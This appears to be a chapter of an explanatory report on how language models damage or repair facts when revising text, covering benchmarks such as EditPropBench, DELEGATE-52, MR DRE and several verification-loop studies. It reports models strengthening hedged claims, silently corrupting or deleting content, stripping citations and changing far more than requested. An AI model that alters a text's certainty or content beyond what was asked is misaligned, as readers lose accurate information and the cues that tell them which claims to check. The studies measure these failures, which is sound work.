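Suppose an editor looks up Boeing's costs and changes $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion in the finished article. The sentence now says that costs rose 8.3% to $63.1 billion, which implies a previous figure of about $58.3 billion instead of $65.7 billion. The growth rate and the "headwinds" are still wrong. A reader who checks the $63.1 billion against the filing will find it correct, and may then trust the rest of the sentence more.

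In the clinic report, a search for "43%" won't find "344 clinics" or a sentence saying that paper is "nearly as common as software". To correct those, the editor or the model has to work out that they depend on the 43%.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measured how well models update the sentences that depend on a changed fact. Kruthof generated research papers from a list of facts, and so knew in advance which sentences depended on each fact. Models were then told to change one fact. In one paper, the size of a dataset went from 215 documents to 80, so the models also had to update the description "medium-scale", the phrase "neither tiny nor sprawling" and a reference to "a few hundred items". On average, about 16 sentences in each paper depended on the edited fact.

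The models updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the number or used a standard label such as "medium-scale". When the wording was looser, the five systems updated between 14.8% and 70.5% of the sentences, so even the best, Claude Opus, missed about 30%. Find-and-replace would have missed all the loosely worded sentences. Asking Opus to plan its changes first lowered its score to 55.5%. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left out some affected sentences or made the model too cautious when editing.

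The papers in the test were artificial, but 37% of the 199 real dataset and benchmark papers Kruthof checked also contained a descriptive claim that depended on a number. The test didn't include new figures calculated from the edited one, so the results don't show how often a model would update the 344.

The opposite mistake is to remove too much. *DeltaLogic* (2026) edits single premises in logic problems and distinguishes *inertia* (keeping an outdated answer) from *over-flip* (changing an answer when the edit was irrelevant). Small models that did well on the original problems made mistakes after such edits. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) studied a related case where a claim loses one source of support but still has another. They told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate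 B had priority, so the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority.

Ten open models switched correctly 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score. When the existing answer, B, also had the highest score and was still the right choice, they kept it only 46.7% of the time. Letting them write a brief explanation first raised that rate to 74.5%. Telling them to consider the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across four sets of problems. The high rate of correct switching may therefore partly reflect a tendency to drop any answer whose support someone has questioned.

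In the clinic report, a user might write, "The 43% has no source, so take it out." The model should then remove the 344 as well. But it should keep the statement that some clinics lose referrals, which an audit supports, even if a draft attributed the losses to using paper. A model that cuts nearby claims whenever a user withdraws one would correctly remove the 344 but would also wrongly remove the statement about referrals.

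Both decisions would be easy with a record of *provenance*, meaning where each claim came from and what supports it. Park and colleagues point to truth maintenance systems, which Doyle described in 1979. These programs store each conclusion with its justification. An entry for the 344 would list the 43% and the 800, so withdrawing the 43% would also withdraw the 344 unless the record contained another justification for it. An ordinary draft has no such entries. The model has to reconstruct them from the prose, and a later revision may have cut the sentence that showed the calculation.

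Without a record, one can sometimes work backwards from a visible failure. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) does this for conversations in which an assistant misunderstands a request. In one example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant notes the opposite. Every flight it suggests from then on is wrong. Starting again would discard the misunderstanding, but also everything the assistant had understood correctly.

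Their method uses the user's rejection of a suggestion as evidence. For each constraint *i* that the assistant has recorded, it calculates the probability that the constraint wrongly excludes what the user wants:

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\bigl[1 - \ell_i(x)\bigr]$$

Here *b*(*x*) is the probability that the user wants option *x*, given the conversation and the rejection, and ℓ*ᵢ*(*x*) is 1 if the constraint allows *x* and 0 if it excludes *x*. Suppose four flights are equally likely. The recorded departure time excludes three of them, and a recorded preference for direct flights excludes the other. The departure time then has a 75% probability of being wrong. The method deletes a constraint if this probability is high, asks the user about it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise keeps it. After a failed suggestion, the method reached the right answer in 46% to 79% fewer additional turns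 than the best alternative.

An editor can use similar reasoning to trace an error in a report. The model calculated the 344 clinics with paper books as 43% of 800. If the clinic survey counts only 232, the 344 is wrong, and since the official register confirms the 800, the error must come from the 43%. But in the conversation about flights, the user rejects the wrong suggestion, while a report may go through every revision without anyone having a reason to question the 344.

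## What rewriting changes without being asked

When someone asks a language model to shorten a report or change its tone, the revision changes more than the wording. Researchers have measured changes in how confidently a text states its claims, what it contains, and which sources it cites. These changes can make true sentences false and remove the signs that help readers see which claims to doubt.

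No study discussed here follows a claim that a model made up on its own from draft to draft. Some researchers started from real findings, real documents or planted errors, and others scored whole reports. Their results show what rewriting does to text in general, but are only indirect evidence of what it does to the 43% in the clinic report.

### Hedges that disappear

A radiologist wrote that the extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other possibilities. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, paraphrased the sentence, it simply attributed the space to COPD. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this *certainty distortion*, a change in how confidently a text states a claim when the task was to preserve its meaning. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change from an original to its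 rewrite is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{original})$$

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

Nobody can measure *c* directly, so Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts without being told which was the original. They gave it each pair in both orders, with five options ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". If its two answers picked different texts, the pair counted as a tie. A slight difference counted as much as a clear one, so the rate shows how often certainty changes but not by how much.

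To test the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers had 129 people rate 240 pairs of texts. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's rating better than a randomly chosen reader would, though any single rating could easily be wrong.

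Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings. The rate reached up to 75% when the models rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times*. The rates for the radiology sentences were lower, from 12.5% to 38%.

Newspaper style explains part of the higher rate, since phrases like "Scientists have discovered" express little doubt. But when the same judge compared the findings with real news texts about them, it found a change in only 24%. That comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information and other aims.

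Most of the models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. There were exceptions. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 were about even on scientific text, and Llama weakened medical claims more often than it strengthened them. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on the news task:

| Model | Any change | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
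| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |

When GPT-5.4 rewrote news, it weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, which counts against the paper's conclusion that models have a general bias towards certainty. But it strengthened claims in 16% of medical paraphrases and weakened them in about 3%, so the direction depends on the task as well as the model.

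The experiment closest to revising a report used whole documents. When the models rewrote or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For full radiology findings, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the claims. These figures depend on the judge correctly matching each claim with its counterpart in the new text, and Belem and colleagues have not yet validated that step against human readers.

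Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty helped only partly. The average share of sentences that changed fell from 64% to 42% for news rewrites and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which removes the average bias, but a reader of any one sentence is not much better off because around 40% of sentences still changed.

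It is unclear why models strengthen claims when they rewrite. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether a model strengthens a claim and whether it endorses that claim when asked directly. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of each genre, or that later training rewards decisive answers, but they did not test either explanation.

In the clinic report, certainty distortion would do the most harm to claims that the first draft stated carefully. "Clinics may lose referrals" could become "Clinics lose referrals", which would be a new error if it isn't true. The sentence about the 43% had no hedge. If it had said "43%, though this is a guess", a revision that dropped the last five words would have removed the only warning. That wouldn't have added a false claim, but it would have given readers less reason to check the figure.

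### Repeated paraphrasing

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, five times in all, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. For medical sentences, the share that had become more certain kept rising. With Claude Haiku 4.5, that share rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five, while the share that had become less certain stayed roughly flat.

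If each paraphrase strengthened a random 20% of the sentences that earlier ones had not strengthened, and nothing reversed the change, about 67% (1 − 0.8^5) would be stronger after five paraphrases. The observed share was 40%, so the strengthening accumulated, but at a falling rate. As with the survival of false claims, some sentences are probably much more vulnerable than others. The medical sentences contained about three times as many hedges and similar markers per 100 words as the scientific ones, so each paraphrase had more to weaken, though Belem and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish the cause.

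*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar process with translation. Distortion accumulated along a chain of translations, and its severity depended on the languages and the chain's complexity. The paper calls some degradation inevitable, though careful prompting reduced it.

That study examined facts and meaning, not confidence, so the two results don't conflict. Scientific certainty may have levelled off because a model can keep most of the wording when it paraphrases a paraphrase, but has to replace nearly all of it each time it translates.

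The two kinds of distortion respond differently to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Belem and colleagues report that earlier studies, including the one on translation chains, found less distortion at lower temperatures. In their own experiments, setting the temperature to zero increased certainty distortion, mostly by making more claims sound certain. A user who lowers the temperature to protect the facts in a report may therefore lose more of its hedges.

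### Damage over twenty edits

The largest study of damage to the content itself is by Laban and colleagues, who used the pairs of edits described earlier, in which the second edit undoes the first. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each of its 310 test cases has a real document, five to ten pairs of edits, and a set of related files that the edits don't require. A full run has ten pairs of edits, or 20 interactions.

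Ordinary measures of text similarity don't work well for detecting harmful changes. If a recipe changes from 200 g of butter to 800 g, almost all the text is the same but the dish is ruined, while a change to 0.2 kg does no harm. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, compares each with the original, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Even GPT-5.4, when asked to judge similarity, agreed only moderately with these programs.

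The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of about 25% of the content by the end of a run. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

Most runs did not decline as steadily as these averages do. Laban and colleagues counted a *critical failure* whenever a run lost at least 10 points out of 100 in a single pair of edits, and such failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19.1 points per run, and critical failures caused 86% of that, or about 16.5 points. Only 38% of its runs had a critical failure, so those runs lost roughly 43 points each to such failures. Its smaller errors together accounted for less than 3 points per run on average.

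A user who carefully compares the first two drafts and finds no damage still has little assurance that the tenth is undamaged. Stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer runs, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

The kind of damage also depended on the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong. The researchers counted items such as ingredients before and after each pair of edits. They classed a fall in the count as deletion and any other loss as corruption, including cases where a model dropped one ingredient and invented another. In a report, deletion leaves the reader with less information but may remove a false claim, while corruption creates new errors. If a revision changed the 800 clinics in the official register to 300, the sentence would look as complete as before.

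GPT-5.4 did more damage to longer documents, ending with a score of 91% for those of about 1,000 tokens and 60% for those of about 10,000. Unneeded files in its context lowered its score from 78% to 72%. Tasks that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting it up and merging it again, were harder than local ones. Over 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 59%, though the losses slowed.

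The scores compare a document only with an earlier version of itself. A model would therefore lose points for silently correcting a false figure but not for keeping every false claim through all 20 interactions. This is the conflict between faithful editing and removing errors described earlier.

### Objections to the test

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out every file in full. With the file and code tools mentioned earlier, four models' final scores were about 6 points lower on average, and GPT-5.4's was 3 points lower.

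The software developer Simon Willison doubted that this was a fair test of tools. In a comment on Hacker News, he wrote that a model that reads a whole file and writes it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". He argued that regular users already know that sending long texts through a model this way damages them, and that editing tools that replace or insert a passage exist to avoid it. He concluded that the results reflect the design of the tools more than the models.

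Willison also suggested that the better models might have used the code tool to replace passages. Laban and colleagues' records partly support this. GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits with code alone and scored 3 points lower with tools than without them, while GPT-4.1 made 10% that way and scored 9 points lower. But even GPT-5.4 wrote out the file text itself in about half of its edits, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems built around local editing.

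Most current products edit parts of a file instead of rewriting all of it. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. OpenAI's Codex applies patches to marked parts of a file, and several others replace exact passages. Some choose the editing format to suit the model. However, these are coding agents, and models preserved code better than any other material in DELEGATE-52, even without such tools. It is unclear whether the same methods would protect a recipe or a financial statement as well.

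In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published later, members of the team accept much of the criticism. They describe the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified set of tools, which doesn't measure whether a model completed its tasks or whether users were satisfied. They report losses of 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python. They also say that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight, which is plausible, but they give no measurements of such a system.

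The tasks also differ from most revision requests, since few people ask a model to split a report into files by topic and then put it back together. A request to shorten the clinic report is simpler, but it can't be scored automatically in the same way because it has no reverse edit. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of how much three ordinary revisions would damage a report. The finding about rare, severe failures may apply better to ordinary revisions, because it concerns how the losses are distributed rather than their size.

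There seems to be no published rerun of DELEGATE-52 with newer models or better editing tools. The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher, since GPT-4o ended at 15% and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, at 72%. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) presents a newer test, OfficeEditBench, which checks whether agents leave protected content alone when they edit office files. According to the paper, a failed check doesn't always mean a damaged file. One check rejected the exact approved value because the reference value had been rounded.

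### Reports that lose earlier content

Research agents damage their own reports even when they do what the user asks. Chen, Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with unguided reflection described earlier, also gave five agents specific feedback. Their benchmark, MR DRE, uses research questions for which experts listed the points a good report should cover. A judge model scores each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered, before and after the revision. In one condition, the simulated user asked for a single missing point. In another, the user asked only for a format change, such as bullet points or a short summary at the top.

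The agents made the requested addition at least 90% of the time, and most followed formatting requests just as often. But they also damaged points the first draft had covered. Chen, Li and colleagues measure this damage with the *break rate*, the share of previously covered points whose score fell.

| Agent | Reflection only | One missing point | Format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 20% |
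| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 20.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 28% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 8.5% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 24% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 9.9% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 22% |
| DR Tulu | 11.4% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 16% |

A revision can add what the user asked for and still make the report worse. Suppose a list has 20 equally important items and the first draft fully covers 12 of them, for a score of 60%. Adding one more raises the score by 5 percentage points. If the revision also reduces 31% of the original 12 to partial coverage, the score falls by about 9 points, for a net loss of about 4. In the experiment, asking for one missing item lowered coverage by about 6 percentage points on average.

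The break rate somewhat exaggerates the damage, because it counts every fall in a score and ignores every rise. If the judge scored an unchanged passage slightly lower the second time, the drop would count as damage. But inconsistent scoring alone would not lower the average coverage, which fell for all five agents after formatting requests.

More revisions did not repair the damage. Over four drafts, some agents made gradual progress and others made almost none. Agents also undid earlier corrections. By the fourth draft, Sonar's reports satisfied only 66% of the requests made so far, although every earlier request was in its context. Agents broke fewer points when the user asked for several additions at once, so it may be better to send requests together than one at a time.

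If a revision of the clinic report dropped the passage about referrals, the report would be less complete but no less accurate. The break rate doesn't show whether the lost passages were true, or whether true or false claims were more likely to survive. Chen, Li and colleagues also tested agents running on models that were modest even at the time, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so current products may do better.

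### Missing citations

MR DRE also measures how well the sources support a report. Besides citation faithfulness, it reports *groundedness*, the share of all claims that their sources support:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{cited claims}} \qquad \text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

In first drafts, faithfulness ranged from 63% to 83%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Revision usually lowered it. When the feedback concerned only format, faithfulness fell by 9 to 20 points for OpenAI's agent and by 30 to 36 for Sonar. DR Tulu lost at most 6 points under any kind of feedback.

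Faithfulness fell most, by between 56 and 67 points, when Sonar received only the instruction to reflect on its report and revise it. This was mainly because 68% of the revised reports had no citations. If those reports counted as zero, they alone would account for about 51 of the average 61 points lost.

Suppose a version of the clinic report has 100 claims, 60 of them cited and 45 supported by their sources. Its faithfulness is 75% and its groundedness is 45%. If a revision removes every citation and changes nothing else, groundedness falls to zero, even though the same claims are still true. If a different revision keeps the citations and adds 15 invented, uncited claims, faithfulness stays at 75% and groundedness falls only to 39%. Groundedness therefore falls much further when a revision removes citations than when it adds false claims.

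Losing the citations still does harm, because they are usually a report's only record of where its claims came from. Anyone checking the report has to find every source again, and the next revision starts from a draft where true and invented claims are harder to tell apart.

For the other agents, Chen, Li and colleagues report that the causes varied. A claim can lose its support if the model moves the citation to a neighbouring sentence, or if it rewords the claim so that it goes beyond the source. The second case would overlap with certainty distortion. For example, a study that found clinics "may" lose referrals doesn't support the statement that they do. MR DRE doesn't separate these possibilities.

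The researchers tried two remedies. One turned the user's feedback into a step-by-step editing plan. The other passed the report to a separate model with web search, which made the changes in place of the original agent. When the user asked OpenAI's agent for one missing point, these remedies protected the content but not the citations:

| | Points damaged | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
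| No remedy | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| Editing plan | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| Separate model | 10.7% | −30.4 |

A reader comparing the two drafts would find most of the earlier content in place and might assume that its sources were too.

### Rewriting the whole text or part of it

If unrequested changes come from rewriting, the obvious remedy is to rewrite less. A local edit can't drop a hedge or a citation from a sentence it doesn't touch. But few experiments have directly compared local edits with full rewrites, so it is unclear how much this helps in practice.

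*PatchWrite* compared two ways of repairing errors, rewriting a whole section and editing locally, but used scripts for both. The author planted eight kinds of error in 24 short articles and repaired each error both ways. Rewriting changed an unrelated statement, that "the encoder uses 12 layers", in all 192 cases because, as the paper states, the author wrote the script to always change 12 layers to 16. Local edits preserved the statement in all 192. The result shows that the safeguards work, but it doesn't measure how often a model would make such a mistake. Two readers, the author and a friend, preferred the local edits in all sixteen pairs they compared, but those pairs also came from the scripts, so the same limitation applies.

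In further tests, a live model, Qwen3.7-plus, proposed the local edits itself. The software accepted 75% of them. The rest failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the software does not allow. Adding one sentence to the instructions solved the problem. No live model rewrote whole sections for comparison.

*PatchWrite* rejects any citation that isn't in the article's bibliography and any number that isn't in its experimental log, but it can still accept a wrong citation. In one edit, the model replaced an invented reference with a real one from the bibliography that belonged to a different claim, and the check accepted it because the reference existed. The check would also accept the 43% if somebody had copied it into the clinic report's list of approved figures.

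*MemMend* (2026) compares the two methods more fairly, using a system that corrects answers to questions about stored memories. Live models corrected answers to the same 886 questions, either with local patches or by rewriting the whole answer. The patched answers scored 0.8 points out of 100 higher on word overlap with the reference answers, with no clear difference in judged quality. The benefit of patching might be larger in a long report, which has much more unrelated text that a rewrite could damage, but this experiment can't show that.

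Models also tend to change too much when a small edit would do. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs that five leading models made to nearly correct programs. All the repairs worked, but they changed far more than necessary, often restructuring the program or adding checks for problems nobody had mentioned. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the original code reduced these extra changes. For the clinic report, the equivalent would be to name the sentence that needs to change and ask the model to leave everything else alone.

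A stricter approach is to have software enforce the limits. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) give each edit a "contract" that states which version of the document it applies to, which files the model may change, how many lines may differ, and which passages must stay word for word. The software saves the edit only if it meets all these conditions. In one example, the user asks for a new title, so the contract allows two changed lines and protects the author's name.

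To test this, the researchers introduced faults after the edit but before saving, such as removing a protected passage. They ran 30 tasks with three small or older models, twice each.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Local edit without checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Local edit, merged with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Local edit with a contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
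| The same, with a second model reviewing the contract | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git, the version-control system most programmers use, merged the edits without reporting a conflict in 176 cases but still let through 123 faults, because it compares lines of text and has no record of what the user allowed.

The table shows that keeping an edit small is not enough to protect the rest of the document. The result also has to be checked against what the user permitted. The table doesn't show that local edits do more damage than whole rewrites, because the researchers, not the models, introduced the faults. In the clinic report, a contract that protected "Some clinics lose referrals" would have prevented the change to "Clinics routinely lose referrals" in the third draft. But a contract that protected the sentence with the 43% would have preserved it just as reliably, and Chen, Yu and colleagues note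 that their checks don't establish factual correctness.

Local edits can also fail because the software has trouble finding the right passage when the same words occur more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) gave software the correct edits in several formats, to test the formats separately from the models. With search and replace, the software produced the intended document in only 81% to 94% of cases. In one set of 97 edits, it failed on 11, each time because the search text matched several places.

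More seriously, an edit can be too local. Kruthof divides a document into sentences that state the changed fact, sentences that depend on it, and protected sentences that should not change. The *collateral damage rate* is the share of protected sentences that a revision damages. A model that changes only the sentences stating the fact does no collateral damage, but it leaves every dependent sentence out of date. A low rate is therefore a good sign only if the model has also updated the dependent sentences.

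Rewriting can be the better choice when much of the text depends on the change. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) tested this on news summaries that later developments had made outdated. Local repair improved the summaries, especially when a figure or a status had changed. Full rewriting did better overall, because many developments changed the meaning of the whole story.

How much of the clinic report needs correcting depends on the size of the error. If the survey had put the share of clinics on paper at 41%, an editor could replace the 43%, recalculate the 344 and leave the rest alone. But the true share is 29%, and by the third draft the report urges action on the grounds that nearly half of the region's clinics still use paper. Changing only the two numbers would leave that argument in the report with no figure to support it.

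## Checking a draft against outside evidence

If a model can read the clinic survey while it revises, it can detect that the 43% is wrong and replace it with the right number. Revision can remove a large share of a draft's errors when the right source is available.

The proofreading benchmark *CLFEC* tested how well models correct professional texts with and without web search. On paragraphs whose only errors were factual, GLM-4.7 made 38% of the necessary corrections without search and 78% with it. Kimi-K2.5 went from 31% to 68%.

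*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings, checks each claim against the filing, and rewrites the claims that fail. For a calculated figure, such as a profit margin, it looks up the inputs in the filing's tables and redoes the arithmetic. On one set of questions, 3.6% of the system's claims contradicted the evidence or lacked support, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o received the same search results as the system, its rate fell to 11.3%, so better search explains part of the gap. Checking and rewriting removed about two thirds of the remaining errors.

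However, the new system did not answer more questions correctly. With the same search results, it got 75.1% right and GPT-4o got 75.8%. The checks seem to have removed false statements accompanying the answers more than they corrected the answers themselves.

### From claim to repair

For the clinic report, the procedure would go like this:

1. Split the draft into atomic claims, as in the scoring methods described earlier.
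2. Write a question for each claim that leaves out the claim's own answer, such as "What share of the region's small clinics keep their appointment book on paper?"
3. Answer each question from sources, without the draft in the context.
4. Compare the answers with the draft. The register supports the 800, the survey contradicts the 43%, and no source mentions the manager's remark.
5. Repair or delete what failed. The 43% becomes 29%, the 344 becomes 232, and the remark goes.

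The second and third steps keep the draft out of the input to the model that answers the questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) showed why this helps in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In their example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, but the model answers "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. They tested the method on 56 questions that ask for lists of this kind, using Llama 65B, an early open model.

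| Method | Share of names that were right | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Check with the draft in view | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Check with the draft hidden | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Draft hidden, each question answered alone | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

With the draft hidden, the check left in nearly a third fewer wrong names. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat its own false claim when that claim is in its context. The test was small, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

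Chain-of-Verification used no outside sources, so it could recover only information already in the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields. If asked the neutral question about clinics, the model would probably make up a second percentage. A mismatch between the two percentages would show only that at least one was wrong.

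*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks a passage using web search. A model writes questions about the passage, and software searches Google for each one and keeps the most relevant extract. The model then states the answer that each text implies and edits the passage only if the answers differ. In one example, a passage says people's nostrils switch every 45 minutes during sleep. An article gives about two hours, so the model changes only the time.

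An editor could make a text perfectly supported by replacing it with any document it found. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original survived:

$$\text{preservation} = I \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{character edits}}{\text{original length}},\; 0\right)$$

*I* is 1 if the revision fully preserves the intent of the original and 0 otherwise. Huang compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor that received the same evidence. On factual passages, EFEC raised the share of supported text by 12.9 points but preserved the intent of only 16% of passages. RARR raised the share by 8.0 points and preserved the intent of 90%.

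RARR edits a claim only when sources disagree with it. No web page is likely to contradict a remark that a clinic manager never made, so RARR would leave the invented quotation in the draft.

### An audit of the corrections

Evaluations of these systems often assume that the checker is right. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, using 160 questions about European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims, compared each with five guideline passages, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. The study tested four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

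The checker marked claims as refuted 606 times in the first round, and the researchers audited every case by hand. Only 284 were real errors. In 235 cases, the guideline supported the claim and the checker was wrong. Another 50 claims had support in other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

Many of these cases repeated the same claim. Grouping them left 59 distinct errors, which a practising internist confirmed, and 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted.

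| Result of the correction loop | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The final claim was correct | 38 | 18 |
| The claim became narrower or weaker | 8 | 17 |
| The correction did harm | 4 | 15 |
| The claim stayed as it was | 1 | 12 |
| The checker still refuted it at the end | 6 | 8 |
| The result varied between runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop fixed 64% of the real errors, but it also turned 15 correct claims into false ones. For each claim the checker marked as refuted, the rewriting model received a one-sentence reason and an instruction to fix the problem. When the reason was wrong, the model could make a true claim false. In the clinic report, a checker that found the register for a neighbouring region might lead the model to wrongly change the figure of 800.

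The number of correct claims refuted by mistake is less certain than the number of errors. The internist confirmed only the errors, and when GPT-5.4 judged the 235 claims counted as mistakenly refuted by the checker, it also refuted 113 of them. Either the two models make similar mistakes or some of those claims were wrong.

A single run caught at most 41% of the 59 errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%, depending on the search method. Masimov and colleagues attribute the difference to chance variation in the models' output and recommend running the check three times. But each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so any one draft may not have contained all the errors. Checking the same draft three times might therefore add less.

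Repairs also introduce errors in other systems. Guo and colleagues examined 300 rewritten claims and found that 4.1% introduced an error. In one case, a draft falsely claimed that a company's operating margin had risen by 3.2 percentage points, and the system changed the figure to 1.2 when the correct one was 1.1. The risk grows with the number of repairs, from 7.9% for answers with two repairs to 14.3% for answers with three or more.

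Some edits are unnecessary. In *CLFEC*, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.09 edits per 100 characters to error-free paragraphs with search, compared with 0.46 without it. In paragraphs with factual errors, only 53% of GLM-4.7's edits and 56% of Kimi-K2.5's matched the reference corrections, even with search. The scoring accepted only one correction per error, so some of the other edits may have been valid.

### When the checker finds nothing more

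The cardiology system stopped rewriting once the checker refuted no claims, which happened in 85% to 95% of cases. The final answers may still contain errors. A claim that was false in an earlier draft can pass because the model corrected it, because the model weakened it until no passage contradicted it, or because the checker missed the error in the new version.

Repeated rewriting gives a false claim several chances to get past the checker. Suppose that a rewritten claim is false with probability *q*, and that the checker accepts a false claim with probability *m* and a true one with probability *a*. If the model keeps rewriting until the checker accepts the result, then

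$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q\,m}{q\,m + (1-q)\,a}$$

Suppose the checker catches 80% of false claims (*m* = 0.2) and accepts 95% of true ones. If the model guesses the clinic figure and is wrong 90% of the time, about 65% of the figures the checker accepts will be false. More rounds don't reduce that share, because each new guess has the same chance of getting through. If the model can read the survey and gets the figure wrong only 5% of the time, the share falls to about 1%. The source therefore has to be available to both the checker and the model that makes the correction.

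The main result of the cardiology study depends on the checker in the same way. Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error. But this counts only claims that the checker still refuted at the end, so it leaves out any error the checker accepted. They also describe a roughly tenfold improvement, from 284 false claims to 32 answers, which compares claims with answers. The 32 answers contained 49 false claims, so the number of false claims fell about sixfold. The corrections had introduced 17 of those 49.

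To estimate what the checker had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. After weighting, the estimated error rate was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The checker had accepted 14,274 claims, so about 450 may have been false, or roughly one for every four answers. The errors were small but could matter to a doctor. For example, one claim put a threshold for the heart's atrial rate at 175 beats per minute, but the guideline gives 170.

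### A chain of models without sources

Error scores can also fall when models revise one another's work without sources. Jamshidi and colleagues had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B write on ten topics, including DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and everything the earlier models had written. In chains of three, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

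In this experiment, however, the models always appeared in the same order. GPT-5.3's average score in the paper equals the average for all first answers to six decimal places, and LLaMA's equals the score for the last answers in chains of three. The fall could therefore be due to revision, or only to LLaMA scoring lower than GPT-5.3 on this measure.

A separate comparison of all six possible orders partly separates the two explanations. The table averages the two orders that end with each model.

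| Position | Hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 first (main experiment) | 0.418 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.3 last | 0.332 | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek-V3 last | 0.295 | 0.779 |
| LLaMA last | 0.267 | 0.771 |

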